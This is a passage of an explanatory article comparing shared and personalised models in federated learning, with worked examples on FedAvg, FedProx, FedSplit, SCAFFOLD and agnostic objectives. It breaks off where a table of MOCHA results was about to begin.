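# One shared model or personalised models in federated learning

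## How federated learning works and why the parties' best models differ

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. Each party trains on its own records and sends the resulting changes in the model to a server, which combines them and sends back an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it to a data centre. Their method produces a global model, a single set of parameters that every party uses. This works well if the parties' data are similar. If they are not, a party may do better with a local model, trained only on its own data, or a personalised model, which is its own but also draws on what the others learned.

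### Who takes part and what they send

The parties are usually either phones or organisations such as hospitals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a range of up to ten billion devices or 2 to 100 organisations. A hospital is almost always online and can keep its own model between training rounds. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and 5% or more of the phones in any round drop out before they finish. A method that needs every party to keep and update its own model therefore suits hospitals better than phones.

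Both kinds are in use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's speech recognition for Siri, medical records at hospitals and fraud detection among banks. Federated learning appeals in medicine because the total number of patients may be large while their records are spread across health systems that cannot easily centralise them, as *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains. A current example is the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres. According to Dana-Farber, one of its members, models are sent to each centre, trained there and returned with a summary, while individual clinical data stay inside. The platform covers four centres and more than a million patients, according to The ASCO Post's *AI as collaborator in cancer research and in clinical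 care*, and in March Fred Hutch (2026) reported eight test projects running on it.

The updates reveal less than the data, but they can still expose private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs are a list of which words occur in a text. A phone's update to this model is non-zero exactly at the words its owner has typed, so a dishonest server could read those words from the update. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual defences. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many parties' updates. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the finished model hardly depends on whether any one party took part.

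Phones running Gboard used to compute model updates themselves. In the newer system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe, the phones encrypt their training data and upload it to server hardware that decrypts it only for programs listed in a public log. For a Japanese language model, the old system used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Moving the data to servers does not make different users' typing more alike, but it does mean that "the data never leave the device" is no longer true of the best-known deployment of federated learning. Since 2024, Google has defined federated learning by the party's control over its data, wherever the data are held.

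### One round of FedAvg

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Suppose there are m parties, party i has nᵢ samples, and there are N samples in total (N = mn if each party has n). One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset of the parties. With phones it can pick only among those that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. It sends them the current parameters, w.
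3. Each chosen party improves w on its own data by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of samples, computes the gradient of the loss, moves a short step against it (w ← w − η∇ℓ, where η is the step size), and repeats this for several batches or several passes over the data.
4. Each party returns its altered parameters, or the change in them.
5. The server averages what comes back, with weights in proportion to the parties' sample counts, and the average becomes the new w.

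If a party with 300 samples returns 2 for some parameter and a party with 100 samples returns 4, the new value is 2.5. Avent and colleagues say that training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

Parties take several local steps between averages to save communication. McMahan and colleagues divided a standard set of handwritten digits among 100 simulated parties and counted the rounds a network needed to reach 99% accuracy. When the digits were shuffled before being divided, the network needed 626 rounds with one gradient step per round, but only 20 with five passes over the local data in batches of ten. When most parties held only two of the ten digits, the same change reduced the count much less, from 483 to 229, because between averages each party's copy moves towards its own digits and away from the others. FedProx,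 a 2018 variant, penalises that movement. Averaging also depends on a common starting point. When two networks trained on the digits began from different random parameters, their average was far worse than either network, but it was better than both when they began from the same parameters.

More training rounds can often fix slow convergence, but they cannot fix a global model that has converged to a solution that is wrong for a particular party.

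### Two objectives and the model a party actually wants

Write Lᵢ(w) for the average loss of parameters w on the samples that party i holds. FedAvg tries to solve

minimise over w: (1/N) · Σᵢ nᵢ Lᵢ(w)

which is just the average loss over everyone's samples. This is the global objective. At the other extreme the parties do not communicate at all, and each solves the purely local objective

minimise over wᵢ: Lᵢ(wᵢ)

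on its own. Neither expresses quite what a party is after. A hospital wants to do well on next year's patients, and last year's records are only a sample of what it will see. If Dᵢ is the distribution that party i's data come from, its own best model is

wᵢ⋆ = the w that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(w, z)] on a fresh sample z from Dᵢ.

No party can compute wᵢ⋆, since no party knows Dᵢ. Minimising the local objective estimates wᵢ⋆ from little data. Minimising the global objective uses far more data but fits a compromise between the parties, which *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) describes as a fit to the "average client". If all the Dᵢ are the same, that compromise is also each party's best model, and the global objective is the local one with more data.

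How far apart the parties' best models lie is therefore the quantity to watch. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, measure it by a number R, where

R² = (1/N) · Σᵢ nᵢ ‖wᵢ⋆ − w̄‖²

and w̄ is the sample-weighted average of the wᵢ⋆. They caution against reading w̄ as the optimal global model. It is only a reference point from which to measure the spread.

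### Three ways for data to differ

R is a distance between models. Parties can have very different data without having very different best models, depending on what differs in the data. Let x be an input and y the right answer to it.

The parties' inputs may differ while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift, where P(x) varies from party to party but P(y | x) does not. For example, two people write with different slant and stroke width, but an "a" written by either of them has the same label. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian et al., 2025) simulates covariate shift with fifty parties that hold the same classes of picture, where each party's pictures have a different type of corruption.

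A label may be more common in one party's data than in another's. Photographs of kangaroos are much more common in Australia than elsewhere, though kangaroos look the same everywhere.

The right answer to the same input may also differ between parties, which the literature calls concept shift. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (Kulkarni, Kulkarni and Pant, 2020) gives the example of a keyboard that has to complete the sentence "I live in ...", where the right next word depends on the user.

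Covariate shift does not necessarily make the parties' best models differ. Under squared error, the best prediction for input x at party i is the average answer there, fᵢ(x) = Eᵢ[y | x], which does not depend on how often x occurs at that party. If the parties share P(y | x), the same function is best for all of them, and a model that can represent that function can serve everyone. A model too simple to represent it can have different best fits at different parties. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with one party's inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another's between 2 and 3. If the model can only be a straight line, the best line is y = x − 1/6 for the first party and y = 5x − 37/6 for the second. If the model can also include a squared term, y = x² is the best fit for both.

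Extra layers do not fix concept shift, because the network receives the same x from both parties and can return only one output. Where f₁(x) and f₂(x) differ by d, any single prediction leaves two equally weighted parties with an average excess error of at least d²/4. Adding inputs can help, and Avent and colleagues suggest giving the keyboard model context such as the words a user types often or the app that is open. If the inputs include the user's home town, one global model can complete "I live in ..." for users in different towns. This requires the relevant fact to be available as an input, and often it is not.

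When parties differ only in how often each label occurs, their best models differ only on ambiguous inputs, because P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y) by Bayes' rule. For example, if a kangaroo and a deer would be equally likely to produce a certain blurred photograph, a party whose animals are 90% kangaroos should put the chance of a kangaroo at 90%, and a party with the reverse mix should put it at 10%. The two parties should agree on a sharp photograph. Similarly, a legible 7 should be labelled 7 even at a party that holds mostly 3s and 8s, which is why one network could reach 99% on the handwritten digits even though the split looks extreme.

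The division into three is a simplification. Avent and colleagues also list differences in how things with the same label look (parked cars have snow on them in some places) and in the amount of data each party holds. They expect real datasets to mix several kinds of difference. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, found no consensus among researchers on how to classify or measure heterogeneity.

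### Too little data, or other people's

Parties whose best models differ should not necessarily train alone. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Three parties, such as hospitals measuring the effect of a procedure, each want to estimate the true average at their own site. Individual measurements at a site have variance 10 around its true average, and the true averages have variance 1 across sites.

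With 5 samples, a hospital working alone has an expected squared error of 10/5 = 2. All of it is variance, meaning error that comes from the luck of a small sample. If the three hospitals pool their estimates, the variance falls to 10/15, about 0.67. But each hospital then uses the average of three sites instead of its own, and the expected squared gap between the two is 2/3, also about 0.67. This is bias, meaning error that comes from fitting the model to other people. The total is about 1.3, so sharing gives a lower error than working alone. With 25 samples each, working alone gives an error of 0.4. Sharing gives a variance of 0.13 plus the same bias of 0.67, for a total of 0.8, which is twice the error of working alone.

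More data reduces the variance but does not change the bias. This is why local models overtake the shared one in this example at 10 samples per hospital, and why Kulkarni and colleagues expect global models to do better where local datasets are small and similar, and local models where they are large and different. A model between these extremes, kept close to the shared one by a penalty or combined with it in a weighted average, has a little of each error. It is harder to say whether such a model ever does much better than the better of the two extremes, or exactly when local training wins in general.

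### Excess risk, for one party and on average

Raw error is a poor way to compare parties, because some have noisier data than others and would do badly with any model. Excess risk subtracts the unavoidable part. For party i with model ŵᵢ it is

ERᵢ = E[ℓ(ŵᵢ, z) − ℓ(wᵢ⋆, z)], with z a fresh sample from Dᵢ,

and the average excess risk is (1/N) · Σᵢ nᵢ ERᵢ. If all parties have the same distribution and use the same model, the individual figures and the average are one number. Under heterogeneity they can come apart badly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues note that the average guarantees party i no more than ERᵢ ≤ (average) · N/nᵢ, which is a weak promise to a party with few samples.

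Suppose one clinic has 900 patients and another has 100, and each clinic's model is a single number, judged by squared error. The best value is 0 for the large clinic and 1 for the small one. The global objective is minimised at about 0.1, which gives the large clinic an excess risk of 0.01 and the small clinic 0.81. The average is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.81 = 0.09. The small clinic's excess risk is nine times the average and close to the maximum of 0.9 that the bound allows, which someone who saw only the average would miss. If single measurements have variance 1, the small clinic would have had an excess risk of 0.01 using only its own 100 patients.

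Part of this comes from the weights. Weighting each clinic equally, rather than each patient, moves the compromise to 0.5, where each clinic has an excess risk of 0.25. This helps the small clinic a great deal but hurts the large one, and it raises the patient-weighted average excess risk from 0.09 to 0.25. No choice of weights removes the disagreement between the clinics.

The large party can also lose by sharing a model. In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, two hospitals have 5 samples each and a third has 25. When all three share a model instead of training alone, the error falls from 2 to 1.55 for the small hospitals but rises from 0.40 to 0.41 for the large one, which contributed most of the data. The average error, weighted by samples, falls from 0.86 to 0.74.

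Real differences of this sort can be hard to tell from noise. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a model across the Danish and Norwegian registries and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. On Norwegian patients, the federated model scored 0.791 and Norway's own model scored 0.802. But the intervals around these scores overlap (0.763 to 0.816 and 0.777 to 0.827), so the federated model may be no worse for Norwegian patients. On Danish patients, the federated model and Denmark's own model scored almost the same, 0.805 and 0.806.

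Boutros warns of "unexpected imbalances in model accuracy", which a mean alone will not show. Kulkarni and colleagues complained in 2020 that most work tested the global model on everyone's data together and rarely looked at results for individual parties. Reports can easily add the score at the worst-served site, as Manjah, Remacle and colleagues did in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data* for simulated hospitals that predict readmission within 30 days. In one set-up, a partly shared model beat FedAvg by 0.025 on average (0.831 against 0.806) and by 0.065 at the worst-served hospital (0.822 against 0.757).

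## The case for one shared model

A shared model is trained on more data than any party has alone. In *Federated Asymptotics*, Cheng, Chadha and Duchi (2022) study personalised methods, but first explain why one model for everyone is a natural starting point. The pooled data are "(relatively) plentiful", training across many devices is already hard to engineer, large models have done very well without personalisation, and different devices may well hold similar data.

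A shared model can also serve a party that has no data yet. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, the variance is 10 within a site and 1 across sites. Suppose a fourth hospital opens and uses the pooled average of three hospitals with 5 samples each. The expected squared error is 1 from the new hospital's difference from a typical site, 1/3 from the differences among the other three, and 10/15 from measurement noise. The total is 2, the same as the new hospital would get from five measurements of its own. With thousands of hospitals in the pool, the error would be about 1, and a hospital working alone would need ten measurements to match that.

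One shared model is easier to test and maintain than many personalised ones. A developer can run one set of tests before release and look for faults in one set of parameters. With a million personalised models, nobody can inspect each one, and the developer usually cannot see the data used to personalise it. A personalised model can also lose accuracy on other parties' data, which matters to a hospital whose mix of patients changes.

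Extra inputs can help a shared model handle some concept shift, which is the obvious objection to using one. The user's home town does this for the keyboard. In the extreme case the input includes the party's identity, i. A single function f(x, i) can represent any collection of separate models f₁(x), ..., fₘ(x), so a large enough shared model can compute anything they can. In practice identity is a poor input, because it means nothing for a new party and the model must learn each party's peculiarities from that party's few samples. Region, language or type of equipment works better, since what the model learns from one party also applies to similar parties.

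Where such inputs are available, heterogeneity is mainly an optimisation problem. A good shared model exists, but FedAvg may be slow to find it or may converge to a different one.

### How local steps pull the parties apart

Two parties and a model that is a single number are enough to show the problem. Let the parties' losses be

L₁(w) = ½w² and L₂(w) = (9/2)(w − 10)².

Party 1's loss is smallest at w = 0 and party 2's at w = 10. Party 2's loss has nine times the curvature, so the sum of the two losses is smallest at w = 9, where their gradients, w and 9(w − 10), cancel.

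If FedAvg starts at 9, the right answer, with a step size of 0.1, one local step takes party 1 to 8.1 and party 2 to 9.9, and their average is still 9. If each party takes a second step before averaging, party 1 reaches 7.29 and party 2 reaches 9.99, and the average drops to 8.64. It drops because party 2 is almost at its optimum of 10, so its gradient is close to zero, while party 1 is still far from its optimum of 0 and keeps moving. Over many rounds, the shared model settles at 8.39 with two local steps per round and at 6.06 with ten. With very many local steps, each party reaches its own optimum, and the shared model settles at 5, the plain average of the two.

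In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift and prove that it can slow FedAvg even if every party takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly. For any number of local steps above one, there are losses for which the error after T rounds is at least of order G²/(μT²), where G measures how much the parties' gradients differ and μ is the minimum curvature of the losses. Smaller steps reduce the drift, but training then takes more rounds.

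FedAvg goes wrong in the example because the parties' losses differ in curvature, not because their optima are far apart. If both losses had the same curvature, the best compromise would be 5, and FedAvg would settle there however many local steps it took. Karimireddy and colleagues find something similar for quadratic losses under their own algorithm, where the best number of local steps is about β/δ. Here β is the maximum curvature and δ is the amount by which curvature differs between parties. The optimisation can therefore be easy however large R, the spread of the parties' best models, becomes. When R is large, though, each party gets a well-optimised model that is far from its own best one.

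### FedProx

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, designed FedProx for parties that differ in speed as well as in data. FedAvg requires every chosen party to make the same number of passes over its data, and in practice the server often drops those that do not finish in time. If slow phones hold different data from fast ones, dropping them also changes what the model learns.

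A round of FedProx differs from a round of FedAvg mainly in the local training. Each of the K chosen parties starts from the current model wᵗ, and party i approximately minimises

hᵢ(w; wᵗ) = Lᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖²

instead of Lᵢ(w) alone. With λ = 0 and the same number of gradient passes at every party, this is FedAvg. A larger λ holds each party closer to wᵗ. The parties' separate solutions last only until the server averages them, although the same penalty can also define personalised models that the parties keep.

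"Approximately" has an exact meaning here. A solution w is γ-inexact if

‖∇hᵢ(w; wᵗ)‖ ≤ γ‖∇hᵢ(wᵗ; wᵗ)‖.

A party with γ = 0 has solved its problem exactly, and a party with γ = 0.1 has reduced the gradient to at most a tenth of its starting size. Each party can have its own γ in each round, so a slow phone can return unfinished work.

To analyse the method, Li and colleagues need a measure of how much the parties disagree. Write L(w) for the global objective, the sample-weighted average of the Lᵢ. The dissimilarity at w is

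B(w) = √( average of ‖∇Lᵢ(w)‖² / ‖∇L(w)‖² ),

with the same weights in the average. If all parties have the same loss, B = 1. In the two-party example B is 1.4 at w = 0 and 3.6 at w = 8.33, and it grows without limit near w = 9, because there the parties' gradients stay large while their average goes to zero. Li and colleagues therefore assume a bound on B only where ‖∇L(w)‖² is above some tolerance ε.

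Their main theorem gives the expected progress in one round:

E[L(wᵗ⁺¹)] ≤ L(wᵗ) − ρ‖∇L(wᵗ)‖²,

where

ρ = 1/λ − γB/λ − √2·B(1+γ)/(λ̄√K) − βB(1+γ)/(λ̄λ) − βB²(1+γ)²/(2λ̄²) − βB²(1+γ)²(2√(2K)+2)/(λ̄²K).

Here β limits how fast the gradients can change, and λ̄ is λ minus an allowance for losses that curve downwards (λ̄ = λ if the losses are convex). The leading term, 1/λ, is the progress of an ordinary gradient step. The remaining terms subtract from it to account for unfinished local training, for using updates from only K parties, and for gradients changing as parties update their models. If ρ stays positive, the squared gradient averaged over the rounds is at most ε after a number of rounds of order Δ/(ρε), where Δ is the initial gap to the optimum.

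The conditions are strict. Li and colleagues used ten parties per round in their experiments (K = 10), so B must be below about 2.2 even if every party solves its problem exactly. With B = 2 and convex losses, ρ is positive only if λ is more than about 79 times β. The values of λ that worked in their experiments were between 0.001 and 1. They stress that the theorem's conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

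Li and colleagues' analysis does not show that FedProx needs fewer rounds than ordinary distributed SGD (stochastic gradient descent), in which parties take one gradient step and then communicate. For convex losses, exact solves and enough parties per round, they suggest λ ≈ 6βB², which gives ρ ≈ 1/(24βB²). If the variance of the parties' gradients is at most σ², then B² is at most 1 + σ²/ε, and the number of rounds is of order βΔ/ε + βΔσ²/ε². Distributed SGD has the same rate, although FedProx may do much more local work per round. Li and colleagues also note that methods with local steps can do worse than distributed SGD when the parties' data differ.

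### Partial work and the penalty

The case for FedProx therefore depends on its experiments. Li and colleagues generated synthetic data for 30 parties, with one setting for how much the true models differ and another for how much the inputs differ. They also used four real datasets:

| Dataset | Parties | Samples | How the parties differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,000 | 69,035 | two digits each |
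| FEMNIST letters | 200 | 18,345 | five of ten letters each |
| Shakespeare, next character | 143 | 517,106 | one speaking role each |
| Sent140, sentiment of tweets | 772 | 40,783 | one Twitter account each |

A full round of local work was 20 passes over the data. In each round, 0%, 50% or 90% of the chosen parties were stragglers, which completed only a random number of passes between 1 and 20. FedAvg discarded the stragglers' work, while FedProx averaged it in. The main reported result was that FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points with 90% stragglers. Li and colleagues give the gain as 18.8% in the abstract in the conference proceedings, but still give it as 22% in the full text published with it.

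The 22% and 18.8% figures each combine the effects of accepting partial work and adding the penalty, so neither estimates what the penalty adds. With ten parties per round and 90% stragglers, FedAvg was averaging the work of about one party, so much of the gain could come from keeping the other nine parties' work. Li and colleagues separate the effects by also running FedProx with λ = 0, which accepts partial work but has no penalty. This made training faster and more stable than FedAvg on all five datasets. Adding the penalty stabilised it further, made some diverging runs converge, and raised accuracy in most cases. The runs without stragglers test the penalty most directly, because FedAvg and FedProx with λ = 0 are then the same algorithm, and the penalty helped there too. Li and colleagues show the separate effects only as curves.

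The best values of λ suggest that the penalty's contribution varies a lot. Li and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on each dataset. The best value was 1 for the synthetic data, MNIST and FEMNIST, where the researchers had created the differences between parties. It was 0.001 for Shakespeare, where the parties are real roles, and 0.01 for Sent140, where they are real accounts. These values are not strictly comparable, because the models and losses differ, but they give little reason to expect a strong penalty to be generally useful on naturally divided data. On synthetic data with identical parties, the penalty could slow training. A rule that raised λ by 0.1 whenever the loss rose, and lowered it by 0.1 after five falls in a row, worked well on the synthetic datasets.

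Flower's *FedProx*, a re-implementation in an open-source federated learning framework, repeats the straggler experiment five times per setting, but only on MNIST.

### Exact local solutions and the wrong shared model

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, object that FedProx can settle on the wrong model even when every party takes part and solves its local problem exactly. FedProx stops changing the shared model when the parties' displacements from it cancel out, whereas at the correct model their gradients cancel out.

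The two-party example shows the difference. If the shared model is at c, party 1 returns λc/(1 + λ) and party 2 returns (90 + λc)/(9 + λ). The shared model stays put when the average of these is c. For λ = 1 that means

½ · [c/2 + (90 + c)/10] = c,

so c = 9/1.4 ≈ 6.43, although the true optimum is 9. The reason is that a steep loss hardly gets to use its steepness. A party whose loss has curvature a pulls on the shared model with effective strength aλ/(a + λ), which is 0.5 for party 1 and 0.9 for party 2. Party 2 should have nine times the influence of party 1 but has less than twice as much.

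A stronger penalty reduces the error and slows training:

| λ | Where FedProx settles | Remaining distance to that point after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.43 | 30% |
| 9 | 8.33 | 70% |
| 100 | 8.93 | 95% |

This is consistent with the convergence theorem. B is unbounded near the optimum, so a more accurate answer requires a larger λ, as Li and colleagues say. With a fixed λ, some error remains however many rounds are run. Pathak and Wainwright also saw this in a simulated regression with 25 parties, 500 samples each and 100 parameters. FedProx, and FedAvg with 10 or 100 local steps, did not reach the lowest loss, while FedAvg with one local step did.

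Their remedy, FedSplit, gives each party's penalty its own centre. Party i keeps a vector zᵢ, and the shared model x is the average of these vectors. In each round, the party solves its problem with the penalty centred at 2x − zᵢ instead of x, then adds twice the gap between its solution and x to zᵢ. If a party's solutions keep landing on one side of x, its centre moves to the other side. With λ = 9 in the example, party 1's centre settles at 10 and party 2's at 8, and both parties then return exactly 9. When FedSplit stops moving, every party's solution equals x, which requires ∇Lᵢ(x) = λ(x − zᵢ). The differences x − zᵢ sum to zero because x is the average of the zᵢ, so the gradients also sum to zero and x is the true optimum.

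Pathak and Wainwright also prove that FedSplit converges quickly when the losses are smooth and strongly convex. With exact local solves, their bound on the error is multiplied by 1 − 2/(√κ + 1) each round, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the example κ = 9, so the bound halves each round. The local solves can also be approximate. In a logistic regression, ten gradient steps per round tracked the exact version to within one part in a million. However, training a neural network on phones doesn't meet the proof's requirement of convex losses or the algorithm's requirement that every party update its own zᵢ in every round.

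### SCAFFOLD's correction terms

SCAFFOLD corrects the gradients instead. Party i keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, c. Each local step becomes

w ← w − η(∇Lᵢ(w) − cᵢ + c).

The correction subtracts the party's own direction, cᵢ, and adds the whole group's. After its local steps, a party can update cᵢ from the gradients it has already computed, without another pass over its data.

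In the two-party example, the gradients at the optimum are 9 and −9, so c₁ = 9, c₂ = −9 and c = 0. Party 1 now follows the gradient w − 9, and party 2 follows 9(w − 10) + 9 = 9(w − 9). Both move towards 9, and extra local steps only bring them closer. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), a newer analysis of the algorithm as people commonly use it, also describes the ideal correction as the one that makes each party's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum.

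Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges however different the parties are. They test it with logistic regression on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, divided among 100 parties, with 20 taking part in each round. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy when all, 90% or none of the data were sorted by label before being divided.

| Method | Local passes | All sorted | 90% sorted | None sorted |
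|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | one step | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |
| FedProx | 1 | over 1,000 | 979 | 459 |
| FedProx | 5 | over 1,000 | 794 | 351 |
| FedProx | 20 | over 1,000 | 916 | 351 |

On fully sorted data, FedAvg gets worse with every increase in local work, and its best result takes more than three times as many rounds as SCAFFOLD's. SCAFFOLD also slows with more local work, from 77 rounds to 266, so its corrections do not fully remove the effect of drift. Shuffling just a tenth of the data cuts FedAvg with 20 passes from more than 1,000 rounds to 18 and leaves SCAFFOLD with only a small lead. Drift may be much less of a problem on ordinary data than on the extreme splits that researchers often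 test.

Karimireddy and colleagues fixed FedProx's λ at 1 and say that tuning it might help, so the FedProx rows are not a fair measure of how well the method can perform.

With a small neural network and fully sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached a best accuracy of 0.801 within 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.787 for FedAvg. When a tenth of the data was shuffled, SCAFFOLD reached 0.842 and FedAvg 0.828. Karimireddy and colleagues call for much more extensive experiments before drawing conclusions.

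SCAFFOLD also needs parties that take part repeatedly. A phone that takes part only once never uses the cᵢ it has stored. The bound on the number of rounds includes the ratio of all parties to those in each round, which is 10,000 if a thousand of ten million phones take part at a time. In the EMNIST test with fully sorted data, SCAFFOLD took 143 rounds to reach 45% accuracy with 20 parties per round and 790 with one. Li and colleagues tested a different gradient correction, which estimated the group's gradient afresh from ten of 30 parties. On synthetic data that differed between parties, it was unstable and did worse than FedProx. These corrections therefore look better suited to hospitals than to phones.

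### When the wrong minimum is accurate enough

Models are trained to work well on new data, not to minimise loss on past records. Su, Xu and Yang (2021) use this point to answer Pathak and Wainwright in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx*. They repeated Pathak and Wainwright's simulation with 25 parties but measured the distance to the true parameters that had generated the data. FedProx, and FedAvg with 5 or 10 local steps, still failed to bring the gradient of the global objective to zero. However, they ended at almost the same distance from the true parameters as FedAvg with one local step, and FedAvg with 5 or 10 steps got there in about a fifth or a tenth of the rounds.

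All the parties in that simulation had the same true parameters, w⋆. FedProx gives some parties too much weight and others too little, but if everyone's expected loss is smallest at the same w⋆, any set of positive weights leads to w⋆ on average. The wrong weights only make the estimate somewhat noisier. For models with d parameters that are linear in some fixed features of the input, Su and colleagues prove that the expected squared error falls to at most

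σ²κd/(Nν),

where σ² is the noise variance and ν measures how well the pooled inputs cover every direction. The minimax optimal rate for someone holding all the data in one place is also d/N, so federated training costs at most a constant factor, κ. (This κ is not Pathak and Wainwright's.) For FedProx, κ is 1 plus the largest local curvature divided by λ, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty does.

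A shared model can be much more accurate than local models when each party's inputs vary in only some dimensions. Su and colleagues gave 20 parties the same true parameters but let each party's inputs vary in only some of 100 dimensions, so no party could learn all the parameters well alone. Once each party covered about 23 dimensions, the group covered all 100, and the shared model improved sharply. For a party with 50 samples, the local model's error was eventually about 107 times that of the shared model.

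When the parties' true parameters differ, the shared model is a compromise, and Su and colleagues can only bound its distance from each party's true parameters by a multiple of Γ, the largest distance between any two parties' true parameters. The more data a party has, the smaller the Γ at which it should leave. In another simulation with 100 parameters, parties with 50 samples did better with the shared model than alone until Γ reached about 7.5, while those with 500 samples did so only until about 0.3. The theory had predicted 7 and 0.22.

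So the reply to Pathak and Wainwright works where parties differ in their inputs but agree on the answers. It does not work for the two-party example, where the true optima are 10 apart. Moving from w = 9 to FedProx's 6.43 lowers party 1's loss from 40.5 to 20.7 but raises party 2's from 4.5 to 57.4, so the total rises from 45 to 78. Whether 9 is the right target depends on whether the shared model should minimise the total.

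### Protecting the worst-served mixture of parties

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, argue that the training data often don't represent the people who will use the model. FedAvg's weights depend on factors such as whose phones are online and charging. In their example, most of the training data come from owners of expensive phones, 70% of whom are technical users, and little comes from owners of cheaper phones, 95% of whom are non-technical. If most of the model's users will have the cheaper phones, the model was trained on the wrong population, and more data of the same kind will not help.

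Agnostic federated learning keeps one model but makes no assumption about the final mix of users. It solves

minimise over w: max over α in Λ of Σᵢ αᵢ Lᵢ(w),

where the αᵢ are non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Λ is the set of mixtures the developer considers possible. If Λ contains every mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on the party with the highest loss, so the objective is to make the highest loss as low as possible. In the two-party example this gives w = 7.5, where both losses are 28.1. A smaller Λ is less cautious. The objective also suits a provider whose customers have no training data, or will not share it, as long as their data resemble some mixture of the training parties.

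Mohri and colleagues show by example that the usual weights can leave one party with a higher loss than necessary, even with unlimited data. Two parties see the same input. At party A the label is always 1, and at party B it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. With equal weights, the best shared model assigns label 1 a probability of 75%, and party B has the higher log loss, 0.84. The agnostic model assigns it 50%, which lowers the highest loss to 0.69.

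The example also shows a weakness in the objective. Party B's labels are coin flips, so no model could bring its loss below 0.69. Compared with the usual weights, the agnostic model reduces party B's excess risk from 0.14 to zero but raises party A's from 0.29 to 0.69, although party A could have had a loss of zero. The result improves for the party with the noisiest data and worsens for the one that a model could actually help. Predicting 80% would minimise the highest excess risk, leaving each party with 0.22, but finding that prediction requires knowing the lowest loss each party could achieve, which is unknown when local datasets are small.

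Small datasets are also a problem for the agnostic objective. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the objective's guarantee for new data depends on the party with the fewest samples, and a typical phone has only a few hundred. Its method therefore protects groups of parties instead of single ones, which Mohri and colleagues also recommend when there are many parties. Someone then has to choose the groups, and a party that the model serves badly gets no protection if its group as a whole does well. Whom to train for is still an open question in current work on shared models. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) again assumes a population that mixes the parties in unknown proportions, which may differ from their shares of the training data.

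## The case for personal models tied to a shared one

Another way to write the global objective is to give every party its own model and then require all the models to be equal:

minimise over w₁, ..., wₘ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(wᵢ), subject to w₁ = w₂ = ... = wₘ.

Requiring all parties to share one model suits those whose best models are the same, but it forces a compromise on those whose best models differ. The argument for personalised models is that agreement should be a soft preference instead. A party may have a model unlike the others', but the further that model departs from theirs, the more the party's own data must support the difference.

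### Multi-task learning

This idea is older than federated learning. Multi-task learning trains models for several related problems together, so that each benefits from the others' data. In 2004 Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil proposed a penalty that pulls each task's parameters towards the average, and *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* (Evgeniou, Micchelli and Pontil, 2005) generalised it. One of their examples is market research, where many people answer the same few questions about products and their preferences have something in common.

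Evgeniou and colleagues minimise the average loss over all tasks plus a quadratic penalty. The penalty Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖² leaves the tasks independent, because each term involves only one task's parameters. Replacing it with Σᵢⱼ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² pulls the tasks together. For m models, this pairwise penalty equals 2m times the sum of their squared distances from their average, so pulling the models towards each other is the same as pulling them all towards that average.

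They also prove that this is equivalent to training one model whose input records which task each sample came from. This partly answers the objection to using the party's identity as an input, because the penalty keeps each party's model close to the average unless the data support a larger difference. A party with no data gets the average model.

*Federated Multi-Task Learning* (Smith, Chiang and colleagues, 2017) brought the approach to federated learning with a method called MOCHA. It trains a separate model for each party and estimates a matrix of relationships between the parties, so that similar parties influence each other more. The parties first update their models with the relationships held fixed. The server then re-estimates the relationships from the models, without needing the data. A slow party can return a rough solution or miss some rounds, but if one party never responds,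 the method converges to the wrong answer.

Smith and colleagues compared the kind of model MOCHA trains with a global model and with local models on three sets of sensor data. All were support vector machines, a type of classifier. The table gives their average error in per cent.

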